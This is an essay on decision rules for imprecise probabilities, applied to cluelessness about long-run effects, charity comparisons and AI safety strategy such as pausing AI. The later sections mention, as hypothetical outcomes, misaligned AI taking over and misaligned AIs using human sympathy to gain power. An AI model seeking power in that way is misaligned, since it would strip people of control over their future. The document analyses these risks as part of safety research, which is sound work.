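# Maximality and other decision rules for imprecise probabilities, applied to cluelessness and AI strategy

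## Why cluelessness leads to sets of probabilities

Maximality is a rule for choosing between actions when the evidence is too weak to give each possible outcome a single probability. Philosophers usually discuss it with its rivals, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin. All three replace the standard rule of decision theory, which is to take the action with the highest expected value (EV). An action's EV is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A rescue with a 60% chance of saving ten people and a 40% chance of saving nobody has an EV of six lives saved.

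That advice works only if people have probabilities to use as weights. In everyday life, they can usually estimate them well enough. This is much harder for someone who wants to do good impartially, counting everyone an action affects, however far in the future. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, face this problem, as do people who work on AI risk for the sake of the long-run future. They need to know whether an action makes the coming centuries better or worse, and some philosophers doubt that the evidence supports any particular probability.

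### Lenman's bandit

James Lenman raised the problem in his 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes Lenman's example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany, around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her was the one decent thing Richard did that day, but it was a catastrophe if judged by its actual consequences.

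Sparing or ending a life changes who is born later, and each changed person changes who is born after that. On Shiller's reconstruction, altering a few individuals in one generation alters at least twice as many in the next, then four times as many, then eight. Acts much less extreme than the one in this story start the same process. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), the central paper in this debate, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, and they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those others were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, whose actions have different effects over a lifetime.

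Lenman argued against consequentialism, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* lay out his argument in steps. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If rightness depends on the actual ones, it is nearly impossible to tell whether anyone acts rightly, including whether Hitler did in starting the Holocaust. But we can easily tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. Greaves points out that the worry extends beyond consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

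Greaves rejects the suggestion that an act's distant effects fade, because the number of people whose identity the act affects grows from one generation to the next. Shiller defends a version of the suggestion. If the laws of nature involve real chance, and chancy events are common, then a small act today may leave the odds of broad social outcomes almost unchanged, much as the position of the three of diamonds before a fair shuffle doesn't affect the odds of which card ends up on top. This argument depends on a claim about physics that Shiller treats as plausible but unsettled.

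The actual effects do not cancel out either. Greaves bases this point on random walks. The sum of many independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, has an expected size that grows with the square root of their number. With a hundred times as many effects, the expected imbalance is ten times as large. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the difference in value between everything one child does in a lifetime and everything the alternative child would have done were smaller than the value of helping one person across the road.

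### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

The standard reply to Lenman is to judge acts by their expected consequences rather than their actual ones. Helping the old lady might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but *not* helping her is exactly as likely to do so. If each possibility has probability *p* and the dictator would do an amount of harm *D*, both acts lose *pD* in expectation, and the difference is zero. The same is true of every such pair of possibilities, so only the foreseeable effects make a difference to which act has the higher EV. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless, because we can still say which act has the higher EV even though we have no idea which will turn out better.

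Lenman anticipated the reply, which needs a principle of indifference that gives possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restriction, this principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to pull a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The probability that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if we divide them into *n* colours, and there is no basis for choosing one division over the other.

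Greaves answers that this refutes the unrestricted principle but not narrower ones. Someone who knows only that a coin will land heads or tails should not be 90% confident of heads, and the statistics behind medical trials rely on similar starting assumptions. She admits that no one has worked out exactly when indifference reasoning is legitimate, but claims that it obviously is when stories mirror each other perfectly. A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, disputes this and argues that her distinction between harmless and harmful cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than she believes.

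### When they do not

Complex cluelessness is Greaves's name for a situation in which the mirror-image stories are missing. It has three conditions, for a pair of acts A and B:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would tend, systematically, to be substantially better than those of B.
2. There are also some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

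Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. When she wrote, charity evaluators ranked it near the top for good done per dollar, based on a calculation that counted the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But saving a child has further effects that the calculation omits, and together they may be far larger than the benefit to the child.

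Population is the most obvious of them. A saved child adds one person for perhaps sixty years and may go on to have children, but a fall in child mortality also changes how many children parents choose to have. Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that the population ends up larger. Mogensen (2019), *Maximal cluelessness*, builds on her paper to question the usual rankings of charities. It leaves even the size of the population open, because some studies find that falling birth rates offset the lives saved and others find only a partial offset. It is also unclear whether a larger population is a good thing. The world may be overpopulated, in which case the indirect harm could exceed the direct benefit. Or more people may mean more inventions and more lives worth living. Greaves also mentions that health services paid for by foreign donors may weaken the pressure on governments to provide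 their own.

The cases for overpopulation and underpopulation are different arguments resting on different evidence, so they lack the symmetry that indifference reasoning requires. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require anyone to be exactly 50% confident of a claim just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

She is less sure how much this matters. Choosing a degree course, taking a job and having children all meet her three conditions, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. So the special unease about charity either is mistaken or has another source. This doubt is fair, but it concerns how the predicament feels more than whether the evidence about bed nets supports a single number.

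### Belief as a set of functions

Orthodox Bayesians hold that rational belief always takes the form of exact probabilities, so everyone should settle on a probability for each possibility, by whatever means, and then maximise EV. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she explores an alternative that uses sets of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every possibility under consideration. On this view, when the evidence fails to favour one function over certain others, a rational person stays neutral between them and keeps them all. The resulting set is the person's representor, also called a credal set. Belief in any single claim is then an imprecise probability, a range of numbers instead of one.

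*Should you go with your best guess?* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates this with a proposed pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. It might also come too early to help, or hold back only the careful developers while reckless ones go on. Someone who has thought hard about these points may be unable to say whether a pause makes catastrophe less likely or more likely, and may also deny that the two are equally likely. *A note against the maximality rule*, a critical reply, reports that in this example, the probability that a pause reduces the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65.

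Such a range differs from a margin of error. Somebody who says "about 55%, give or take ten points" has a best estimate and doubts its accuracy. On DiGiovanni's account, the person has no private best estimate, and the range contains no correct figure that more reflection is bound to uncover. Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher James Joyce that shows the difference. A coin comes from an urn which contains, for every coin with some bias towards black, another with the same bias towards grey. The coin's true chance of landing grey could be almost anything, but the right degree of belief in grey is exactly one half, because the biases balance. The degree of belief is therefore precise despite great uncertainty about the true chance. Imprecision arises when there is no counterpart to the urn's balanced mix of coins, and so no sound way to average the candidate probabilities.

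There is then no single EV to maximise. Suppose a programme does 100 units of good if it turns out well in the long run and 100 units of harm if it turns out badly, and the representor's probabilities of a good result run from 0.45 to 0.60. At 0.45 the EV is (0.45 × 100) − (0.55 × 100) = −10. At 0.60 it is (0.60 × 100) − (0.40 × 100) = 20. Doing nothing has an EV of 0, so the programme is better than doing nothing on some probability functions in the representor and worse on others, and there is no further fact about which option has the higher EV. A person in this state needs a different rule for choosing.

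The programme and doing nothing are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal either. Improving one option slightly shows the difference between incomparability and equality. If the two were exactly equal, any bonus would make the programme better than doing nothing. But suppose the programme comes with a guaranteed bonus of 1 unit. Its EV then ranges from −9 to 21, which still includes zero, so the two options remain incomparable. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The programme with the bonus is still 1 unit better than the programme without it on every function in the set, so anyone should prefer it to the original programme. In this example, the bonus would have to exceed 10 units to make the programme better than doing nothing on every function.

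DiGiovanni applies the idea to evidence. Suppose an open letter calling for an AI pause has nearly 34,000 signatures, and later has 40,000. The extra signatures are slightly more reason to think a pause is wise, and every function in the representor should shift a little. But it would be odd if they settled the matter for someone who had no idea whether a pause helps or harms. Similarly, studying the tractable parts of a question may leave the overall verdict as open as before if the verdict also depends on the intractable parts.

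### The case for a single number

One of the most natural replies from defenders of precise probabilities is that everyone has to choose anyway. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares, who writes about AI risk, arguing that every decision is a kind of bet, including the decision to delay. On this view, someone who backs the pause reveals a belief that it probably helps.

DiGiovanni separates two judgements that this argument conflates: which option has better total consequences, and which option to choose, all things considered. Someone can suspend judgement on the first and still settle the second on other grounds, such as a duty to end a present atrocity or a rule against harming people. This seems right, because a person's choice cannot show that the evidence supported a particular probability. But someone who cares only about total consequences may have no other grounds for choosing.

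A more technical proposal is to average the functions in the representor into one, giving more weight to those that seem more plausible, or equal weight if none does. DiGiovanni answers that the weights are open to the same doubts as the original probabilities. Equal weighting also has the same problem as in the book cover example. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. Spreading belief evenly over side lengths gives a probability of ½ that a cube's side is no longer than half a unit, but spreading it evenly over face areas gives ¼.

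Weights based on intuition are harder to dismiss because they don't require symmetry, only a hunch that is right slightly more often than wrong. DiGiovanni grants that a person forced to name a number may have a favourite, but denies that this makes it the person's belief. Hunches can be systematically misleading, and nobody knows whether hunches about the far future are. Much of the dispute is about whether a hunch about the next thousand years is weak evidence, which would be a reason to use it, or could as easily be biased the wrong way, which would not.

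Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that people who answer murky geopolitical questions with exact probabilities do better than chance, and that a similar process should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do good. Superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments, do beat chance by a wide margin. DiGiovanni's first response is that an imprecise forecast is not a random one, so beating chance does not show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. The second is that success at short-range forecasting may not carry over to the distant future. Philip Tetlock, who ran much of the research on forecasting, reported that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and nobody has scored a forecast about the effects of bed nets or AI policy on the next millennium.

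DiGiovanni adds that decisions depend on many uncertain quantities at once, so modest imprecision about each can become severe imprecision about the result. If a plan needs five independent steps to go well, and each has a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the probability that all five do is somewhere between about 0.08 and 0.33. The forecasting evidence gives good support for fairly narrow ranges on questions like those in the tournaments. Applying it to the far future requires a judgement about how well forecasting skill carries over, which is itself hard to make precise.

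Another objection is that if choosing one number is arbitrary, choosing two endpoints seems even worse. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are vague and that no formal model will capture a vague belief perfectly, but holds that a range still requires fewer unsupported choices than a single number. A commenter on the post was not persuaded, and asked what non-arbitrary standard determines which intuitions are solid enough to narrow the range and which should give way to suspended judgement. DiGiovanni replied that no one has a complete theory of this, including defenders of precise probabilities. That is true, and it leaves the width of the range to individual judgement. The width matters because a narrower range might exclude zero and make the programme above plainly worth funding.

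Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, instead argues from behaviour that a person with imprecise probabilities, when offered certain series of bets, can act in a way that no perfectly rational person would. DiGiovanni maintains that such a person can avoid this without acting against their own preferences. Which of them is right depends on how the person chooses when the probability functions in their representor rank the options differently, and the representor alone does not determine that.

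## Three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

Each function in the representor gives a ranking of the options, and a decision rule for imprecise beliefs uses these rankings to determine which options a person may choose. Here R is the representor, *p* is any function in it, and EVₚ(*a*) is the EV of option *a* according to *p*. If R contains only one function, the three rules below all reduce to maximising EV.

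Maximality permits any option that no alternative dominates:

*a* is permitted if and only if there is no alternative *b* such that EVₚ(*b*) > EVₚ(*a*) for every *p* in R.

The economist Amartya Sen studied the general idea of choosing any option if no available alternative is preferred to it. The statistician Peter Walley used the name "maximality" in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. His version also excludes an option if some alternative is at least as good whatever happens and better in some cases.

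E-admissibility (the E is for "expectation") permits only options that come out best on some function:

*a* is permitted if and only if there is some *p* in R such that EVₚ(*a*) ≥ EVₚ(*b*) for every alternative *b*.

The philosopher Isaac Levi formulated it in 1974, and the statistician I. J. Good had put forward a similar idea in 1952.

Gamma-maximin scores each option by its lowest EV:

choose the *a* for which the minimum of EVₚ(*a*), over all *p* in R, is highest.

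The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out in 1989 which patterns of preference fit this rule.

In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015), Bradley compares the representor to a committee with one member for each probability function. Maximality removes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. E-admissibility removes every option that no member ranks first. Gamma-maximin takes the lowest score any member gives each option and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest.

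Under maximality, an option has to do at least as well as each alternative on some function, which can differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility requires the option to do at least as well as all the alternatives on the same function. Maximality therefore permits everything E-admissibility permits, and sometimes more. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves this and shows that maximality also permits whatever Gamma-maximin selects. He adds that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the representor shrinks, whereas Gamma-maximin usually picks a single option even for someone who is completely ignorant.

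### One example, three answers

Suppose the probability of some event X lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Option A pays 100 if X happens, option B pays 100 if it doesn't, and both pay nothing otherwise. Options C and D pay 40 and 20 for sure, respectively.

| Option | EV if Pr(X) = 0.3 | EV if Pr(X) = 0.5 | EV if Pr(X) = 0.7 | Maximality | E-admissibility | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
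| A | 30 | 50 | 70 | permits | permits | forbids |
| B | 70 | 50 | 30 | permits | permits | forbids |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | permits | forbids | picks |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 | forbids | forbids | forbids |

All three rules forbid D, because C pays 20 more whatever happens. They disagree about C. A has a higher EV than C only if the probability of X is above 0.4, and B only if it is below 0.6. Neither beats C across the whole range, so maximality permits C. But at every point in the range at least one of them beats it, since the better of the two always has an EV of at least 50. C is therefore nowhere-optimal, meaning that it does not have the highest EV on any function in the representor, and E-admissibility forbids it. Gamma-maximin compares the lowest EVs, which are 30, 30, 40 and 20, and picks C. (Maximality would forbid C too if the person could toss a fair coin to choose between A and B,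 which has an EV of 50 on every function.)

If only A and C are available, E-admissibility permits C, because C has the higher EV when the probability of X is below 0.4. If only B and C are available, it also permits C, because C has the higher EV when the probability is above 0.6. It forbids C only when A and B are both available. So comparing options two at a time isn't enough to determine what E-admissibility permits, though it is enough for maximality. Troffaes points out that the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

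Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), give an almost identical example. They see reliance on pairwise comparisons as a limitation of the other two rules, because some slightly different representors lead to different choices under E-admissibility but the same choices under maximality. Bradley takes the opposite view, arguing that if someone may order steak when the alternative is fish, and may order it when the alternative is chicken, it seems odd to forbid steak when all three are on the menu. I think this analogy is weaker than it looks, because adding B reveals something new about C. When A is the only alternative, C has the higher EV on some of the person's probability functions. Once B is added, either A or B has a higher EV than C on each function.

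### Mogensen's case for maximality

Mogensen argues that no alternative to maximality is better overall, so we can't rule it out, but he doesn't argue that it is correct. One of his reasons is that maximality leaves incomparable options unranked. The others are faults in the alternatives.

His case against E-admissibility uses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 90 balls. 30 are red, and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. They then choose between a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow. Many pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Both times they take the bet with the known chance of winning (one third, then two thirds), a tendency called ambiguity aversion.

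No single probability function makes both of these bets strictly better than their alternatives. Red beats black only if the probability of black is below one third. Black or yellow beats red or yellow only if the probability of black is above one third, because the probability of red or yellow is one minus the probability of black. Mogensen concludes that maximality permits this pattern of preferences but E-admissibility does not, which favours maximality if ambiguity aversion is reasonable.

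This advantage is smaller than it seems. Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, as in each of these choices, so E-admissibility also lets people pick red over black and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Neither rule can justify strictly preferring both bets, because red is likelier than black on some of the probability functions and less likely on others. Gamma-maximin requires both preferences. The lowest EV of betting on red is about $33, against zero for black, and the lowest EV of betting on "black or yellow" is about $67, against $33 for "red or yellow".

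Mogensen objects that Gamma-maximin makes pessimism compulsory, since it requires people to act as if the lowest EV of each option were the correct one. He accepts that acting this way may be rational, but not that rationality requires it. The worked example supports him. If C paid 31 instead of 40, Gamma-maximin would still require choosing C, because A and B each have a lowest EV of 30, even though each might have an EV as high as 70.

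### Passing up a sure gain

One traditional test of rationality is whether a bookmaker can sell someone a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues prove that all three rules pass this test if we count only bets that the rule requires the person to accept over not betting. Each such bet has a positive EV on every probability function in the set, so any collection of them does too, which would be impossible if the collection lost money whatever happened.

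Elga's argument instead concerns passing up a sure gain. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession, one against a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and one on H. Each bet gains the person $15 if it wins and loses them $10 if it doesn't. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between them. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

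Suppose the probability of H can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The EV of the bet against H then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the EV of the bet on H ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Both ranges include zero, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the person to refuse each bet when it is offered. Someone who refuses both bets gets nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed $5.

If the person had chosen a complete plan at the start, maximality would have forbidden refusing both bets, because accepting both is $5 better on every probability function. It would have permitted any of the other three plans. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which someone who makes choices one at a time can carry out a plan they would have ruled out in advance.

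Elga thinks it plainly irrational to refuse both bets, though he admits he has no further argument and can only invite readers to picture the case. Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both, since he saw no obligation to use the same probability function on both occasions. When Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, he wrote that its argument was why DiGiovanni's case for cluelessness, which depends on imprecise probabilities, did not concern him.

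Gamma-maximin does better here if the person reasons by backward induction, working out what they would do at the last choice and treating that as settled when making earlier ones. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates this with Odysseus. He would most like to sail past the Sirens untied and stay aboard, but he knows he would jump, so he has himself tied to the mast.

In Elga's case, suppose the person has already accepted the bet against H. Accepting the bet on H as well guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves them with a lowest EV of −$5, so they accept. If they refused the bet against H, they also refuse the bet on H, because its lowest EV is −$7.50 and refusing it yields zero. A person who foresees these choices at the start is choosing between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend Gamma-maximin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp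 sharpness* (2014).

### Paying to avoid free information

Gamma-maximin has a different problem when it is used with backward induction. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that someone who has precise probabilities and maximises EV never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before choosing. In a simple example from Bradley and Steele, one urn contains ten black marbles and another contains ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The bet has an EV of 1 for someone who doesn't know which urn was selected. Someone who finds out first can bet only if it is the urn with black marbles, which raises the EV to 1.5.

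They then suppose that there are still ten black and ten white marbles, ten to an urn, but the person has no idea how the colours are divided. The probability of drawing black is still exactly one half on every probability function in the set, because each additional black marble in one urn means one fewer in the other. So the bet still has an EV of 1. But once the person learns which urn the coin has selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the EV of the bet anything from −1 to 3. This widening of a precise probability after new evidence is called dilation.

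Someone who follows Gamma-maximin will then refuse the bet, since its lowest EV is −1. They can foresee that if they learn which urn it is, they will end up with 0, and if they don't, they will bet and have an EV of 1. Gamma-maximin therefore requires them to pay any price below 1 to avoid being told. Oddly, they also prefer to take the bet before learning which urn it is, but prefer to refuse it afterwards, whichever urn it is. Mogensen cites Brian Weatherson for the finding that Gamma-maximin permits reversals like this.

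Maximality never requires anyone to pay for ignorance. After learning which urn it is, the person may bet or refuse, so they can't predict what they will do. Suppose that, on one probability function, the black marbles are all in the left urn. On that function, learning is worth 1.5 if the person will then bet only when it is the left urn, and −0.5 if they will bet only when it is the right urn. Paying to stay ignorant is worth 1 minus the price. Neither option is clearly better, so maximality permits both.

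Bradley and Steele prove that maximality can permit paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they favour rules with this property over rules that sometimes require the payment. That preference seems reasonable, but maximising EV with precise probabilities does better still, because it never permits the payment.

### Money pumps and separability

In a money pump, a person makes a series of exchanges, each of which seems acceptable, and ends up with less than they started with. Johan Gustafsson uses one against incomparability in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Applied to options A and B from the worked example, the argument goes like this:

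1. The person starts with A. Since A and B are incomparable, they may exchange A for B.
2. Someone then offers A-minus, which is A with 1 unit subtracted from every payment. A-minus and B are also incomparable, because such a small change does not settle the matter, so the person may exchange B for A-minus.
3. The person now has A-minus, which is worse than A on every function in the representor.
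4. It is irrational to go knowingly from A to A-minus in this way. As incomparability allows it, rational preferences cannot contain incomparability.

The person is not required to make either exchange, so the argument needs the premise that it should not even be rationally permissible to make both in sequence. The usual reply accepts this premise but rejects an unstated assumption about the second exchange. Someone who had never owned A may rationally exchange B for A-minus, and the argument assumes that someone who has just given up A may do so too.

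This assumption is called decision-tree separability. It means that what someone may do at any point in a series of decisions depends only on the options they can still reach, not on the options they have already passed up. Without it, a person can refuse A-minus because they gave up A, and so stop at B. In Elga's case, they can accept the bet on H because they refused the bet against it.

Elga defends the idea, though he does not use the term, with an example about Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the bet against H and is now offered the bet on H. In another, the bet on H is the only one she is ever offered. Each choice would have the same monetary consequences in both situations, so he infers that rationality cannot require her to accept in one and leave her free to refuse in the other. He argues that a plan to accept would not change this, because if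 breaking the plan has no effect on her money, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

He also considers letting Sally's choices change her beliefs, so that refusing the bet against H removes the probability functions on which she should have taken it. But then someone who puts on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would have to become more confident of rain, despite learning nothing about the weather. Another suggestion is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, which is the kind of precision imprecise probabilities were supposed to avoid.

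DiGiovanni finds separability much less plausible than the reasoning that leads to incomparability. He thinks that preferring one action for its consequences requires some reason to expect them to be better. Sticking to a plan also usually means acting against one's current preferences, as Odysseus would have to if untied. Someone who refuses A-minus after giving up A can take the past into account without doing this, since they do not prefer A-minus to B. It is still hard to explain why they *must* take the past into account if they care only about outcomes, because the reason to do so lies in the whole sequence of choices and not in anything they can still affect.

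A related objection appeals to deference to one's better-informed self. Caspar Hare raised it in 2010, and Christian Tarsney and colleagues developed a version in 2025. Suppose a fair coin decided which of two boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone then added 1 unit of money to the left box. The left box has an EV of 51 on every function and the right box an EV of 50, so maximality requires taking the left one. But anyone who looked inside would find either A plus 1 against B, or B plus 1 against A, and would have no preference. Someone who follows maximality therefore prefers the left box while knowing that they would lose this preference if they learned more. DiGiovanni answers that deference principles don't establish which action has better expected consequences given our actual evidence, so they give us no reason based on expected consequences to prefer either. This explains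 why deference can't guide an altruist's choice, but anyone who finds both deference and incomparability plausible still has to give one of them up.

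## From charity choices to AI strategy

Mogensen uses maximality to compare two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation can buy and distribute a bed net for about $4.50, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life this way cost roughly $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that effective altruists should give to charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

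Mogensen answers that this holds only if all else is equal. His argument has five steps:

1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in EV between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is incomplete and conflicting.
3. A rational donor's representor is therefore wide enough to include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher EV.
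4. Maximality requires a donor to prefer the malaria charity only if it has the higher EV on every function.
5. So a donor who follows maximality, and cares only about the impartial good, need not prefer it.

The same donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either. Maximality permits both donations.

Step 1 depends on how many people might live in the future. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts every future life equally. Using a conservative projection, Bostrom estimates that cutting extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so raising extinction risk by one in 10¹⁶ would cancel the benefit of saving one child. Bed nets might easily change the risk by that much, in either direction, through their effects on population, the environment and the pace of invention.

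Step 3 is the hardest to defend. Mogensen admits he cannot prove it, partly because nobody has a good theory of how wide a representor should be and partly because people don't always know what their own evidence is. He relies on an intuition that he thinks is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. The numbers involved are so small that a donor could exclude every function that favours Make-A-Wish only with either a good reason to think that bed nets make extinction less likely, or an estimate of their effect accurate to about 16 decimal places.

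### More charities to choose from

E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two charities, but it may forbid Make-A-Wish when there are more. Suppose bed nets increase the population. If that turns out to be bad, family planning programmes would presumably do more good than either bed nets or wishes. For illustration, say that bed nets score 20 on a function where population growth is good and −10 on one where it is bad, that family planning scores −10 and 20, and that a wish scores 1 on both. The wish is then nowhere-optimal, like option C in the earlier example, so E-admissibility forbids it and maximality permits it. (If the donor can split the money equally between bed nets and family planning, the split scores 5 on both functions, and maximality forbids the wish too.)

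Mogensen is not sure that such alternatives exist, since family planning programmes may have side effects that are just as hard to assess. Adding an option that dominates Make-A-Wish but not the malaria charity can also change what maximality permits. He still expects similar results for GiveWell's other top charities.

Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at preventing human extinction escapes the problem. Nobody can observe whether such work improves the far future, so its supporters rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where people can check them. He calls for further study and says only that we should be sceptical, in advance, that maximality will make this work obligatory. He is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain the long run is.

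### Unawareness

DiGiovanni, who has worked as an AI safety researcher, reaches a more sweeping conclusion in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, a 2025 sequence of forum posts. He starts from people's unawareness of possible outcomes. They have not thought of some outcomes at all and have thought of others only coarsely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge range of futures, some far worse than others. Unawareness leaves people unable to specify what they are weighing, whereas under ordinary uncertainty they can at least describe the outcomes and say how good each would be.

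In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated the argument as three premises:

- Normative: to justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher EV.
- Conceptual: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting A's EV to be higher than B's, lower, or equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
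- Empirical: our understanding is in fact that coarse for any pair of actions.

It follows that no one is justified in preferring one action over another on impartial grounds. Other reasons still apply, such as honesty, compassion and care for particular people.

DiGiovanni has since clarified that the normative premise requires only an expectation about the idealised verdict, which can be rough and informal, rather than knowledge of it. The empirical premise is much stronger than anything Mogensen needs, because it covers every pair of actions, including the choice between working on a problem and doing nothing. Taken literally, it is too strong, since an action identical to another except for one extra unit of good would be better on every function. But real choices hardly ever differ in only one respect.

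### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni replaces EV with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. The calculation goes like this:

1. List the hypotheses about the future that we are aware of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Break each hypothesis into more detailed versions. "Misaligned AI takes over" might become one version in which the AI is spiteful and another in which it is indifferent.
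3. Give each detailed version *f* a value, *v*(*f*).
4. Use a set of probability functions, because nothing determines exactly how likely each version is if we take a given action.
5. Work out the action's EV on each function. The UEV is the whole set of results.

In the decision rules' notation, EVₚ(*a*) is the sum of *p*(*f* given *a*) × *v*(*f*) over all detailed versions, and UEV(*a*) is the set of EVₚ(*a*) values for all *p* in R. DiGiovanni then compares actions by dominance, as maximality does. Without that rule, a wide UEV would not by itself make two actions incomparable.

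DiGiovanni thinks the catch-all makes the UEV very wide. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that the campaign could help misaligned AIs win human sympathy, and so take power. Whether this should make them more pessimistic about the possibilities they haven't thought of yet depends on how they came to notice this one. People tend to notice ideas that interest them or that their friends discuss, and no one knows whether this skews their sample of possibilities towards good outcomes or bad ones.

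Sorting all possible futures into categories doesn't solve the problem, because each category still groups together futures that differ in important ways. Even someone who knew how hard it is to detect sentience and how much the public sympathises with AIs would struggle to weigh preventing cruelty to digital minds against losing control of dangerous ones.

### Pausing AI

An AI pause could lower or raise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It might raise the risk if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, so that AI capabilities jumped when it ended. *Should you go with your best guess?* uses the pause as an illustration, but DiGiovanni says there that he isn't confident our beliefs about it should be imprecise enough to affect decisions.

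A calculation shows why extra signatures on an open letter might not settle the matter. Take the earlier range of 0.45 to 0.65 for the probability that a pause lowers the risk, and suppose the new signatures are 1.1 times as likely to appear if it does as if it doesn't. Updating every function by Bayes's rule moves the range to about 0.47 to 0.67, which still includes one half. But evidence only slightly stronger, with a ratio above about 1.22, would lift the whole range above one half. A range this narrow would not leave anyone clueless for long, so DiGiovanni's broader conclusion needs much wider ranges. (Even a probability above one half would not settle the EV, since a pause that backfired might do more harm than a successful one did good.)

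More research might not help either. DiGiovanni suggests that publishing findings about a pause could inspire a worse version of the pause, draw money away from better projects, or antagonise people at AI companies who would otherwise have supported safety work. He also collects other writers' examples of safety efforts that could be good or bad on balance. For instance, public tests of AI ability may help companies improve their models more than they help policymakers.

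### A model of an AI safety intervention

In the third post in the sequence, DiGiovanni models an intervention meant to stop AI systems from permanently taking power from humans, using figures he calls wild guesses. He assumes the intervention's value depends on how it changes the chances of four lasting outcomes.

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
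| Rogue AI values prevail and spread through space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent human values prevail and spread through space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent human values prevail and spread through space | whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The effect on EV is each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome, added up over all four. In one case, the intervention makes the rogue AI outcome 2 points less likely. The benevolent outcome gains 1 point, the malevolent one 0.1 and "anything else" 0.9. If the values are 0.7 for rogue AI, 2 for benevolent humans, −0.2 for malevolent humans and 0 for anything else, the total is

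(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

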